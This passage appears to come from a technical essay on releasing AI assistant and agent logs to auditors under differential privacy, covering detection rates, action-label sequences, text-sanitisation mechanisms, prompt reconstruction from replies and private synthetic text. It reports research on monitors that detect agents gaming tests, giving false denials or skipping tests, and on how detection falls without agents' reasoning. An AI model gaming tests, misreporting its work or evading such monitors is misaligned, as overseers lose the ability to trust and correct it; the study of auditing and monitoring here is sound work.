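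| People affected | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate with a noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.2% |

A simple count is therefore as good as any method at detecting an incident that affects up to three people, and it detects one that affects eight almost every time. But this requires the developer to have known what to count and to have recognised it in every log. Under local release, with one yes-or-no answer from each of 20 million people at ε = 1, an incident would have to affect about 13,600 people for the auditor to have an 80% chance of noticing it.

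Questions about general behaviour are much easier to answer. *The Test of Tests* (2023) converts ordinary statistical tests into private ones and shows that if a test has 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, a private version at ε = 1 matches it with at most five times as much data. An auditor who wants to know whether a new model lies more often than the old one can therefore make up for the noise by collecting more logs. But more logs from other people don't reveal what happened to one customer, so for that the auditor would need some form of access to the raw log of that incident.

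### Treating the model's conduct as public

An auditor could reply that the incident is something the model did, and that the customer's privacy should not protect the model. The guarantee could then cover only the user's secrets and leave the rest of the log unprotected.

In *One-sided Differential Privacy*, Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017) developed a guarantee of this kind for whole records. A policy marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive, and the guarantee protects only the sensitive ones. Withholding the sensitive records and publishing the rest would not protect them. If a building's tracking system reports everyone's location except when they are in the smokers' lounge, a missing report for Bob reveals that he is smoking. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack.

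Their solution is to withhold some non-sensitive records too. The developer suppresses every sensitive record and publishes each non-sensitive one, unaltered, with probability 1 − e^(−ε). A non-sensitive record is therefore missing with probability e^(−ε), so a record is at most e^ε times as likely to be missing if it is sensitive as if it is not. At ε = 1, the developer publishes 63% of the non-sensitive records, and at ε = 0.1 it publishes 9.5%.

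This is much better for an auditor. If the agent's false denial is in a log that the policy marks as non-sensitive, the auditor has a 63% chance of reading it word for word at ε = 1. Under the ordinary guarantee, the auditor has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting the denial and cannot read the real log. The argument about delta no longer applies because the guarantee does not cover the logs that the developer shows.

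The auditor never sees an incident in a sensitive log, though. Bad medical advice or a mishandled conversation about suicide would mostly be in such logs, so the release would leave out some of the worst harms. The protection against exclusion attacks also assumes that the observer knows of no connection between the target record and the others, but one person's logs are closely connected. Suppose an observer knows that someone had ten conversations about the same subject, and none of them appears in the release. If all ten logs were non-sensitive, the chance of this at ε = 1 would be about one in 22,000.

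Selective differential privacy protects only the sensitive parts of a record. Shi, Cui and colleagues introduced it in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) for training language models on private text. Their policy marks individual tokens as sensitive, so in a sentence giving someone's ID number, only the number needs protection. In an audit, such a policy could mark everything the user wrote and let the developer publish the model's replies unchanged.

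But the replies contain the user's secrets too. In a sample customer-service conversation from Shi and colleagues, the support bot's message includes the customer's tracking number. Their policy counts tracking numbers as sensitive, but if a policy marked only the user's words, the number would be published. Searching both sides for names and numbers would catch this case but still miss revealing context, such as Shi and colleagues' example of someone who mentions having two kids. They also found that when the policy overlooked an ID number in the training text, the model increasingly memorised it as its predictions improved, whereas in a published log anyone could read the number directly.

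A reply can also reveal the request without repeating any of its details. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to write text backwards, so it can reconstruct a prompt from the reply. They tested it on 100 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, each probably about 25 to 30 tokens long. Given one reply per prompt from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, it recovered 65% of the prompts exactly. With replies from GPT-4o, it seldom recovered the exact words but often came close to the meaning.

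Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, got similar results with a different method, which needs access to the model's weights. From one reply by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, they recovered about 10% of prompts exactly, and most of the others were close in meaning. Their method gave extra weight to words shared by a prompt and its reply. Accuracy fell as prompts got longer, and the test prompts were mostly ordinary instructions, so neither experiment measures how often an attacker could recover a medical history. Both show that hiding the user's half of a conversation does not hide what the user asked. A real log also contains many replies, and each one gives an attacker more information.

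In DP-MemView, the assistant's replies can be safely published because the model that generates them has no access to the raw memory. It generates them from a differentially private output, so they have the same guarantee. In an ordinary log, the model has access to everything the user wrote, so its replies have no guarantee.

Some kinds of model conduct are harder than others to report without revealing the user's secrets. A report that a model gave instructions for self-harm also reveals what the user probably asked for. A report that it falsely claimed to have finished a task reveals much less about the user. When an agent sends an email, the arguments of the tool call contain the recipient's address and the whole message, while the type of action shows only that the agent sent an email.

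## Agent runs reduced to sequences of action types

A developer could release only the types of an agent's actions, replacing each step with one of, say, ten labels such as "read file" or "send message". Private sequence selection is most likely to work here, because there are far fewer wrong alternatives among ten labels than among a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Ten labels and thirty steps

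Suppose a run has 30 steps and there are ten labels. Five are for looking at something (read file, list folder, search code, search the web, run tests) and five for changing something (edit file, create file, delete file, run command, send message). The error formula gives these average numbers of wrong steps, where labels drawn at random would get 27 wrong:

| What the release hides | Epsilon | Exponential mechanism | Randomised response |
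|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| One step | 3 | 20.0 | 9.3 |
| One step | 5 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| One step | 10 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| The whole run | 5 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| The whole run | 10 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

At ε = 5, permute-and-flip does no better than the exponential mechanism. The exponential mechanism releases the original run only about once in 16 million attempts, so the two error rates agree to about seven digits. Permute-and-flip has a clear advantage only from about ε = 12, where either mechanism releases the original run at least half the time.

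Randomised response at ε = 5 keeps each label with probability 94.3% and leaves 17% of runs unchanged. That is accurate enough for an auditor to use, but it barely hides each step, because an observer who believes the published label will be right 94% of the time. If the secret is that the agent sent four messages, the total epsilon for hiding all four is 20.

Hiding the whole run at ε = 5 leaves an average of 3.5 of the 30 steps correct, compared with 3 for random labels. Differential privacy at this ε allows an output to be at most e⁵, or 148, times as likely under one run as under another. The most accurate rule for this task gives each sequence with at least seven correct steps 148 times the weight of each sequence with fewer. It gets 6.5 steps right on average, the highest any method can achieve across all possible runs.

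### Rules about which step may follow which

Some sequences of actions are impossible, and excluding them reduces the error. Suppose the agent's software makes it look at something after every change, so it never makes two changes in a row. For a run that alternates between looking and changing, the exponential mechanism's average error at ε = 5 falls from 12.7 steps to 10.7. The error of the online mechanism, which randomises one step at a time, falls from 1.7 to 1.3. The improvement is much smaller than on the Gainesville roads because this rule still allows at least five labels at every step.

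A rule that predicts an agent's next step from only its current one seems to be enough. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of four agents into 29 behaviours and measured how predictable each next step was. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and also knowing the previous one reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits.

Order rules also narrow the guarantee because it compares only valid runs. If an agent can enter a five-step procedure only at the beginning and leave it only at the end, replacing the procedure changes five steps at once. A guarantee for one changed step does not hide whether the agent followed the procedure. To hide this, the developer would have to set b to at least 5, which would increase the error.

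The rules should exclude only action sequences that the software makes impossible, not those that are merely improper. An auditor wants to know whether agents submit work without testing it. If the rules excluded such runs, no released run could show this behavior, and a real run that contained it would not be among the candidates.

### Who sets the labels and the rules

The developer has to choose both the labels and the permitted transitions without looking at the private logs. Chen and colleagues took their road network from public traffic counts, and the equivalent source for agents is the tools' documentation and the code that runs them. The auditor should agree to the labels, since a developer could otherwise hide deletions under a vague one such as "run command".

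*Reveree* (2026), which studies agents that reverse-engineer software, comes close to what is needed. It assigns each command to one of six states using a fixed, ordered list of patterns, and fewer than 1% of actions match no pattern. Its finer categories came from reading a pilot set of runs, so a developer who copied the approach would need a non-private pilot set. Fixed patterns can also fit badly. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), a fallback labeller handled 31.17% of the steps in one of four configurations, though less than 2% in each of the others.

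Learning the labels from the logs is riskier than fixing them in advance. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) built a vocabulary of 192 procedures by repeatedly merging actions that often occur together. This is harmless on public benchmark runs, but in customers' logs a label might exist only because one firm's agents repeat an unusual routine, and publishing the list of labels would reveal that routine.

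Each label should also depend only on its own step. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) uses a four-letter scheme in which reading a file counts as "explore", unless the agent recently wrote to that file, in which case it counts as "verify". Changing one write can therefore change the labels of several later reads, so a privacy guarantee that covers a change to one label would not cover a change to one step of the run.

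### What an attacker learns about the user

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured how well language models can infer personal details from tool calls. Their benchmark, PrivacyTrace, has 1,000 synthetic people with 17 attributes each, including age, religion, income, health conditions and name. An agent performed one task for each person in each of four areas (travel, health, shopping and career learning), which produced 4,000 runs with 67,950 tool calls. The attacker had to guess all 17 attributes without seeing the conversation:

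| What the attacker sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Tool names, documentation and call order | 14.53% |
| The same, with results | 24.54% |
| The same, with arguments | 27.71% |
| The complete record of tool calls | 26.25% |
| Complete records of one person's four runs, linked | 32.77% |

The personal information is mostly in the arguments and results. Without them, the attacker scored below the roughly 18% it got when it saw no tool calls at all, so it must have drawn wrong conclusions from the tool names. This shows only that one attacking model could not use the names and their order, not that they contain no information. But the attacker also saw the tools' documentation and which server ran each tool, and ten generic labels would reveal less than that.

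This holds only if the label list stays generic. *IntentMiner* (2025) notes that a tool's purpose often correlates strongly with what the user wants. For example, the label "search clinical trials" suggests an illness, while "search the web" suggests almost nothing.

The main weakness of PrivacyTrace is that its users are simulated. Duan and colleagues matched the profiles to population statistics, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, planned the tasks and played the users, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee realistic behaviour. When planning the tasks, the model had instructions to leave out identifiers and unrelated sensitive information, which real users often include. The same model also ran the agent and served as the main attacker. That overlap probably matters little, since three other attacking models scored between 25.29% and 28.32% on the complete records.

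A more serious gap is that each synthetic person has only four runs. A real customer may have hundreds, with habits that repeat every week, and linking just four complete records raised the attacker's score by more than six points. The published comparison gives no figure for linked runs reduced to names and order. However, from the pattern of actions alone, Oderinwale could tell which agent had produced a run 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. A firm with an unusual workflow might be just as recognisable.

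### What an auditor can see in the labels

Loops, long streaks and missing steps are visible in a sequence of action types, even without the contents of the actions. Deng labelled 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on a benchmark of real software bugs. The longest streak of exploring averaged 4.8 steps in runs that solved the problem and 11.0 in runs that failed. Four edits in a row occurred 0.8 times per solved run and 4.9 times per failed run.

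Deng also reports that a check followed an edit 54.2% of the time in solved runs and 28.1% in failed ones. This comparison is less convincing, partly because the "verify" label includes submitting the final answer. Some of the difference may only reflect that solved runs are shorter and end with a submission. Another passage of the paper gives 28.1% and 13.5% for the same two quantities. The runs also come from Llama models that solved only 16.9% of the problems, so the numbers may not apply to current agents.

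Oderinwale found a similar signal in runs of the agent framework Moatless with the model DeepSeek-V3. Runs with at least five edits in a row failed 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the others. Oderinwale's search tool can also list every run in which the agent submitted its work without running a test, but that list may wrongly include runs in which the agent did test. By these labels, Claude 4 never ran a test within five steps of an edit, yet it solved 59% of its tasks, more than any other agent in the comparison. It may have run its tests through the shell, under a different label.

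The randomisation also adds errors. At ε = 5, five edits in a row all keep their correct labels 75% of the time, and a run with no test appears to contain one 17% of the time. Labels for rare actions are the least reliable. If agents send a message in one step out of 200, only 43% of the "send message" labels in the release will be correct. An auditor looking for unusual sequences of actions would therefore spend much of the time investigating noise, although estimates over many runs can correct for it.

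Loops are common enough to be worth measuring. *Wink* (2026) found them in 5.21% of about 42,800 runs of a coding agent in production, though its detector used the whole trajectories rather than only the action types.

### What disappears with arguments and reasoning

Labels are much less useful for detecting misconduct than for detecting task failure. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to recognise sessions in which an attacker had tampered with an agent's tool calls or their results. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector given the text of the arguments and results scored 0.917, while one given only tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.640, a figure that varied widely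 between repetitions.

These attacks mostly changed what the agent sent or received, not which tools it chose, so the test was unfavourable to labels. Zavrak also shows that using the same tasks in training and testing inflated the score without contents to 0.898, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. Zavrak notes that the weaker detector may be the only option where privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the contents.

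Some attacks do have a suspicious order of actions. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes raising an alarm when an agent reads sensitive data and soon afterwards sends data out. In one example, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. But an agent paying a new landlord would take the same four steps, and only the arguments show whose account received the money. The proposed system reads those arguments. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh have not yet tested it on real sessions.

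Ordinary errors can be just as hard to see. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs, separates skipped or reordered steps from using the right tool with the wrong parameters. Labels can show only the first kind of error. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents most often misbehaved by acting without reading the files they needed, or after misreading them. Labels reveal when an agent deletes a file without having read anything, but not when it read the wrong file first.

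An agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of what it was trying to do. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 82% of the runs in which agents had gamed their tests, but only 44% when the agents' commentary was removed, even though it could still read every tool call and result. *Cadence* (2026) tested a monitor that matches sequences of actions against fixed rules, and 35 of 152 failed tasks triggered no rule. In those runs, the agent had changed the wrong piece of code, introduced a new bug or fixed only part of the problem, but its sequence of steps looked normal.

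An auditor who knows in advance which patterns matter doesn't need the sequence. The developer can sort each run into one of ten agreed categories, such as "edited and never tested" or "repeated the same step ten times", and apply randomised response to the category. At ε = 5 the published category is correct 94.3% of the time, the same rate as for a single step, but the guarantee now covers the whole run, because even a completely different run would change only one symbol. However, the auditor can't discover an order of actions that nobody thought to put on the list.

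## How to score a replacement for free-form text

Action labels don't show an auditor what an agent wrote to a customer. Private selection could in principle choose a replacement for the whole message, but it needs a score for every possible replacement. Replacements with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, so the score determines what tends to be kept from the original message.

Suppose a log contains the sentence "The agent did not delete the customer's files." Changing "not" to "then" reverses the finding. "It left everything the customer had stored intact" preserves the finding, although it has a different word in all eight positions. A good score would rank this paraphrase higher than the one-word change.

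For an audit, the utility of a released text is the probability that the auditor reaches the same finding from it as from the original. This probability depends on what the auditor is investigating. A rewrite that mentions a deletion but omits the agent's denial of it works for counting deletions but not for investigating dishonesty. Researchers usually measure something more convenient, such as the two texts' similarity as scored by a model, how natural the output sounds, or how well a classifier trained on rewritten reviews separates positive reviews from negative ones.

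### Five possible scores

| Score | Does it track meaning? | Largest change if the whole text changes | Is the best score known? | Can candidates be counted by score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | No | The length of the text | Yes, 0 | Yes |
| Edit distance | No | The length of the longest text allowed | Yes, 0 | Only for short texts or small distances |
| Embedding similarity | Subject yes, negation poorly | 2 | Yes, 1 | No |
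| A language model's rating from 0 to 1 | Usually | 1 | Only if the developer fixes it at 1 for the original | No |
| Number of an auditor's k questions with the same answer | Yes, for those questions | k | Yes, k | The answers can, the texts cannot |

Edit distance counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so adding a word is one change, no matter how many later words it shifts. But it tracks meaning no better than Hamming distance does, since the false sentence is one edit from the original and the paraphrase is eight.

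Edit distance also allows more wrong alternatives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, one substitution can turn the eight-word example into about 800,000 other sentences, and one insertion can produce another 900,000. Counting the alternatives is also harder, because a program that reads a candidate from left to right has to store a partial distance for every position in the original. Adjacent distances differ by at most one, which allows up to 3^n combinations at each step, where n is the length of the original. This limit is 6,561 for eight words and more than 10^238 for a page of 500 tokens.

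An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity runs from −1 to 1. Embeddings capture a text's subject much better than they capture negation, so the false sentence could easily score higher than the paraphrase. No useful general limit applies to how far one changed word can move the embedding, so the developer has to assume it can move the score across its full range.

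That assumption makes the guarantee cover the whole text, but it also makes the selection very weak. When the sensitivity equals the full range of the score, the exponential mechanism gives the best candidate at most e^(ε/2) times the weight of the worst. At ε = 10 this factor is 148, so good candidates must make up at least one in 149 of the list to be chosen half the time. Texts that make any sense are far rarer than that among all possible token sequences.

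A language model's rating has the same limit, because it can track meaning only if the developer asks about meaning. *CluSanT* (Awon, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate rewritten texts for grammar, common sense, coherence and cohesiveness. The false sentence about the customer's files would probably do well on all four. To catch the error, the model would have to compare each candidate with the original.

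The most direct way to score a candidate text is to use the auditor's own questions. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and a candidate gets a point for each answer that matches the original's. All texts with the same ten answers then have the same score, so the developer may as well publish randomised answers without any text. At a total ε of 10 for the whole log, randomised response gets each answer right 73% of the time. A model could write a message to fit the published answers, but it would have to invent everything else.

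### Replacing each word with a similar one

Many private rewriting methods avoid scoring whole texts and replace one word at a time. They often use a weaker guarantee called metric differential privacy. For two possible words x and x′ and any output z, it requires

$$\Pr[M(x)=z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=z],$$

where d is the distance between the words' embeddings. Similar words are hard to tell apart, while distant ones may be easy. An epsilon of 10 here is not comparable with an ordinary epsilon of 10, because the protection also depends on the units of distance.

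The usual method adds random noise to a word's embedding and outputs the word nearest to the result. In *dX-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) tried this at ε = 10 on a short note about a patient called Maria Gonzalez. "Diagnosed with depression" became "diagnosed with evanston", while her first name, her house number and the words "prescribed medication" stayed the same. When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it wrote that Maria was diagnosed in Evanston and that her treatment included cognitive therapy, which neither earlier version had mentioned. These plausible false statements are worse for an auditor than the obvious noise they replaced.

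Asghar and colleagues tested 5,000 words and found that, at any epsilon, the method almost always returns either the original word or an unrelated one. It rarely returns any of the 100 nearest neighbours, so even a moderate amount of noise rarely produces a synonym. They compare the original word to Hawaii because nearly every word is isolated in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If you add noise to the location of someone in Hawaii, the result is probably in the ocean, and the nearest state is still Hawaii.

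Their measurements in one 300-dimensional embedding show why. On average, noise has to move a word 2.90 units towards its nearest neighbour before the result is closer to that neighbour than to the original word. A move of only 0.28 units is enough to make the second neighbour closer than the first, and 1.00 unit is enough for the 101st. Noise large enough to replace the original word therefore scatters the output among thousands of others.

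SanText, which selects words with the exponential mechanism, has the same problem. Permute-and-flip would too, because its acceptance probabilities depend on the same distances. Asghar and colleagues propose a second random step that picks among the neighbours of the noisy result according to their rank. This produces more near neighbours, but it cannot restore information lost in the first step. Ranking the neighbours of the original word would be more accurate, but the privacy proof would fail because rank is not a true distance.

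### Smaller sets of replacements

Another approach allows only a few replacements for each word. *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduced CusText, which divides the vocabulary into sets of 20 similar words and uses the exponential mechanism to choose each word's replacement from its set. At ε = 1, a classifier trained and tested on rewritten film reviews judged their sentiment correctly 70% of the time. The figure was 50% with SanText, the same as guessing, and 90.5% with the original reviews.

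CusText does well because it hides less. At ε = 1 a word stays unchanged at most 8% of the time, but its replacement always comes from the 20-word set that contains the original. An observer who knows the sets can therefore narrow the original from 65,713 words to 20 with certainty. If all 20 are illnesses, the observer learns that the person mentioned an illness. In these tests, words missing from the vocabulary also stayed unchanged unless they were numbers. In a real log, those words would include rare surnames and many passwords.

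Repeated words narrow the choice further. Chen, Mo and colleagues counted how many independent outputs an attacker needs to identify a word with 95% confidence. At ε = 8, with the same embeddings as in the accuracy test, five to eight outputs were enough for each of the four words they tried. A name that occurs eight times in a log would give an attacker that many outputs, if they could tell which positions held the same word.

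Awon and colleagues proved that CusText cannot satisfy ordinary local or metric differential privacy at any epsilon when there are two or more sets of words, because words from different sets never produce the same output. Their method, CluSanT, first selects a set at random, favouring those near the original word's set, and then selects a word within it. A parameter k stretches the distances between sets, so a larger k makes CluSanT more likely to choose the original word's set. They tested it on the sensitive phrases in 1,268 European court cases. At ε = 8 with 720 sets, CluSanT's output was about 11% more similar to the original than SanText's, compared with 12% for CusText.

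That result used k = 128, and the guarantee applies to the stretched distances. For two sets originally one unit apart, the guarantee allows an output to be about e^1,000 times as likely for a word from one set as for a word from the other. CluSanT satisfies the definition, but at this setting it hardly hides which set a word came from.

### Reconstructing the original

Word-by-word methods leave clues in the surrounding text that a language model can combine. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) gave models three pairs of original and randomised texts, then asked them to restore other randomised texts. The Yelp reviews in the test averaged 209 words. The total epsilon for a review ranged from 20 to 4,172 across the methods and settings, under the weaker metric guarantee.

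For SanText at a total of 208, reconstruction with GPT-4o mini raised the average similarity to the original reviews from 0.421 to 0.615 and made the text much more fluent. An attacker who had trained on similarly processed reviews then picked the correct author out of ten 69% of the time, down from 83% before reconstruction. GPT-4o mini had restored some of the meaning but replaced the author's style with its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash restored nearly as much meaning but hid the author less well. Its reconstruction raised the identification rate from 43% to 58% for an attacker who had trained only on original reviews.

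Higher similarity did not always make the texts more useful. On posts from a mental health forum, GPT reconstruction raised the similarity score from 0.453 to 0.684, but a classifier's accuracy at recognising the poster's condition fell from 65% to 52%. An auditor who trusted the similarity score would have expected an improvement. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only about 70 test posts.

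Language models can also match randomised text to originals in their training data, as *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed. This is a particular risk for chat logs if the developer also trains models on them. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the best possible attacks with and without context, which gives developers a stricter test than trying existing attacks.

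### Rewriting whole texts with a language model

A language model can paraphrase a message instead of swapping its words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and chooses the next token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. DP-Prompt, from Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, treats this choice as the exponential mechanism. If the developer clips all logits to between b₁ and b₂, a paraphrase of n tokens at temperature T has a total epsilon of

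$$\varepsilon=\frac{2n(b_2-b_1)}{T}.$$

The guarantee covers the whole original text, but epsilon grows with every token the model writes. With a clipping range of 10, a 150-token paraphrase at a temperature of 1.5 has an epsilon of 2,000. Lowering epsilon to 10 requires a temperature of 300, at which the best token is only 3% more likely than the worst.

Utpala and colleagues reported good results with GPT-3.5 at T = 1.5. A classifier judged the sentiment of paraphrased film reviews as accurately as that of the originals. However, an attacker who had trained on paraphrases could still identify which of ten authors wrote a review, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.89, down from 0.99. OpenAI's interface did not expose the logits, so the researchers could not clip them. They argue that logits always stay within some range, but nobody can calculate the epsilon without knowing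 that range.

They did clip the logits of a smaller open model, Flan-T5. At the same temperature, author identification fell to 0.13 against a weaker attacker, but sentiment classification fell to 0.52, and both scores are close to what guessing would give. The privacy proof also assumes that the model was not trained on the private texts, which may be false for a developer that trains on its users' conversations.

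*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compared six rewriting methods at the same stated epsilons. One of them, a 2025 method called DP-ST, replaces simple statements with similar ones from public texts and has a model join them. One test text was a review saying that a product had helped, followed by a request not to share the writer's name or email address. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the text almost word for word, and DP-ST returned "I have used it." At ε = 10, DP-Prompt produced gibberish, and DP-ST wrote "I am being used by Asos." An auditor would recognise the gibberish as noise but might believe the sentence about Asos.

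Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues measured leakage by showing an attacker each output with two possible originals and converting the attacker's success rate into an observed epsilon. DP-Prompt and the word-replacement method DP-MLM, whose epsilons apply to each token, leaked more as the stated epsilon rose. ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to an embedding of the whole sentence, leaked almost nothing in their output text even at a stated epsilon of 1,000. But an attacker who saw the noisy embeddings could identify the original almost every time at the highest settings. The text leaked little mainly because the decoder failed to turn the embeddings back into faithful sentences, which also left the text of little use for other purposes.

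Rewriting also removes kinds of words that matter in an audit. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (Arnold, 2026) compared 9,691 web documents with versions from DP-MLM and a GPT-2 paraphraser, at epsilons from 10 to 250. Both methods used fewer personal pronouns, fewer expressions of time and place and fewer direct questions. The paraphraser also dropped words such as "because" and "although", and used connectives such as "since" and "whereas" up to 2.5 times as often as people do. An auditor may need the lost words to establish who acted, when, whether the user asked for the action and how the model justified it. DP-MLM stayed much closer to the originals, with most frequencies within about 50% of normal, but in the interview test described earlier, it preserved none of the useful content at ε = 10 per token.

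### Fluency as a rule for valid text

The developer could also use a public language model to restrict which texts can be selected, allowing a token only if the model rates it as plausible after the preceding text. If about 20 tokens were plausible at every position, whole-sequence selection with the exponential mechanism would preserve half of the original tokens at an epsilon of about 5.9 per token, compared with 23 for a vocabulary of 100,000. This would greatly reduce the noise, but the output could still contain fluent, false statements such as "The agent did then delete the customer's files."

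The exact counting method fails for free-form text. On a road map, all routes that reach the same road with the same number of errors can share one count. But a language model's next token depends on every token before it, so two different beginnings can rarely share a count. With 20 choices at each step, there are about 10^26 texts of 20 tokens and 10^650 texts of 500, too many to count one by one.

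A rule that looked only at the previous token would make counting possible again, with about 13 billion states for a 500-token page, but the output would make sense only from one word to the next. The developer could instead estimate the counts from a random sample of texts. If every estimate were within a factor of 1.1 of the true count, and the developer could still draw texts uniformly at each distance, the error would add at most 0.38 to the exponential mechanism's epsilon. Sampling cannot guarantee estimates that accurate, because it may miss rare but important branches.

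Real messages also break the rule, because a typing error, a file path or an unusual name may contain a token to which the model assigns a low probability. The original text is then no longer a candidate, so the developer can't use its score of zero as the best score and has to search for the best allowed text. Loosening the rule to admit every such token would bring back most of the noise.

### Candidates proposed by a model

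Asking a model for 20 paraphrases of a private log and using permute-and-flip to select one does not give differential privacy, whatever epsilon the selection uses. The epsilon covers only the choice among the 20 paraphrases. The paraphrases themselves already contain the log's secrets, and a different log would have produced a different list.

Limiting a model to its 40 most likely next tokens, a common setting in text generation, causes the same problem because that shortlist depends on the private text. Utpala and colleagues tested this limit with Flan-T5 at T = 1.75. It raised the sentiment score from 0.40 to 0.67, but it raised author identification from 0.05 to 0.23 and removed the formal privacy guarantee.

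A shortlist of replacements can depend on private data if every candidate outside it can still be chosen. *TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) does this for single words. It lists the words within a chosen distance of the original and adds one catch-all entry for the rest of the vocabulary. This entry's score rises with the number of words it represents. If it is selected, the program outputs one of those words at random. At ε = 2, under the metric guarantee, a sentiment classifier trained on the output was 75% accurate, compared with 52% for the method that adds noise to embeddings.

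For a page of text, the mechanism would almost always select the catch-all entry, because that entry would represent about 10^2,500 sequences. At ε = 10, the shortlisted texts would have to score about 1,150 sensitivity units better than the rest to have an even chance of being selected. If the score is Hamming distance and the guarantee protects one token, the largest possible gap on a 500-token page is 500 units.

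The developer could instead have a model that cannot see the log write a list of possible incident reports. A judge that reads the log then scores each report 1 if it is faithful and 0 if not. The table shows how often the published report would be faithful with the whole log protected at ε = 5. Randomised response here means picking one faithful report and then keeping it or replacing it at random.

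| Reports on the list | Randomised response | Exponential mechanism | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, of which 1 is faithful | 88.7% | 39.1% | 49.9% |
| 1,000, of which 100 are faithful | 21.6% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

On the short list, permute-and-flip clearly beats the exponential mechanism, but randomised response is much better than both. On the long list, selection by score beats randomised response because it can use all 100 faithful reports, and the two selection rules perform almost equally well. If every log had exactly 100 faithful reports, the developer could safely double the exponent of the exponential mechanism and reach 94%. But real logs would vary, and some would match no report.

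The list of candidate reports can be more specific if the developer counts the information used to write it toward the total epsilon. For example, the developer could select the log's subject from a public list with an epsilon of 2, have a model write reports on that subject, and choose one with an epsilon of 5. The total is 7, provided that the model writing the reports sees only the selected subject, not the log.

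## Private text drawn from many people's logs

The text methods described so far randomise one log at a time, which destroys most of its content. A developer could instead release synthetic text written to resemble a whole collection of logs. Each person's logs would have little influence on any sentence, so hiding them would take much less randomness. The auditor would see only text that reflects what many logs have in common, and no genuine logs.

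### One vote per person

Suppose a million people have used an assistant, and the developer wants to publish the 50-token description that fits the most people's logs. A text's score is the number of people whose logs it fits, as decided by a fixed rule, so changing one person's logs changes any score by at most one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible texts. At ε = 1, the general error bound implies that the published text will fit, on average, at most about 1,150 fewer people than the best one, or 0.12% of users. If the best text fits 300,000 people, the published one will fit at least about 298,850 on average.

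The same loss makes the selection fail for rare problems. If one text has 1,000 votes and all the others have none, the selection will almost never choose it, because there are so many others. With 1,200 votes, it would almost always win. Shortening the public list to 1,000 candidates lowers the bound to 14 votes.

The statistics are favourable, but nobody can search 10^250 texts. The method for Hamming distance relied on knowing the best score and counting the sequences at each distance, and neither is possible when the scores depend on a million people's logs. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, cite a proof that generating private synthetic data is cryptographically hard even for simple tables, if the data must preserve the relationship between every pair of columns. They add that using public data can partly overcome this difficulty. All the practical methods use a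 pretrained language model, which contains much public knowledge about which texts make sense.

### Letting logs vote on texts that a model has written

A pretrained model occasionally writes something close to the private data without ever seeing it, but too rarely to rely on. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, proposed using private votes to steer the model, at first for images. They called the method Private Evolution. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text as AugPE, which works as follows:

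1. A model writes a first set of candidates from a public prompt.
2. An embedding model compares the candidates with the private texts, and each private text votes for the nearest candidate.
3. The developer adds noise to the vote counts.
4. The developer draws candidates in proportion to their noisy votes.
5. The model writes variations of those candidates, and the process returns to step 2.

The model that writes the candidates receives only texts chosen by noisy votes, never the logs themselves, so everything it writes has the same privacy guarantee as the votes. In step 2, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the developer can also average the embeddings of several variations of a candidate, which makes the vote depend less on the candidate's exact wording.

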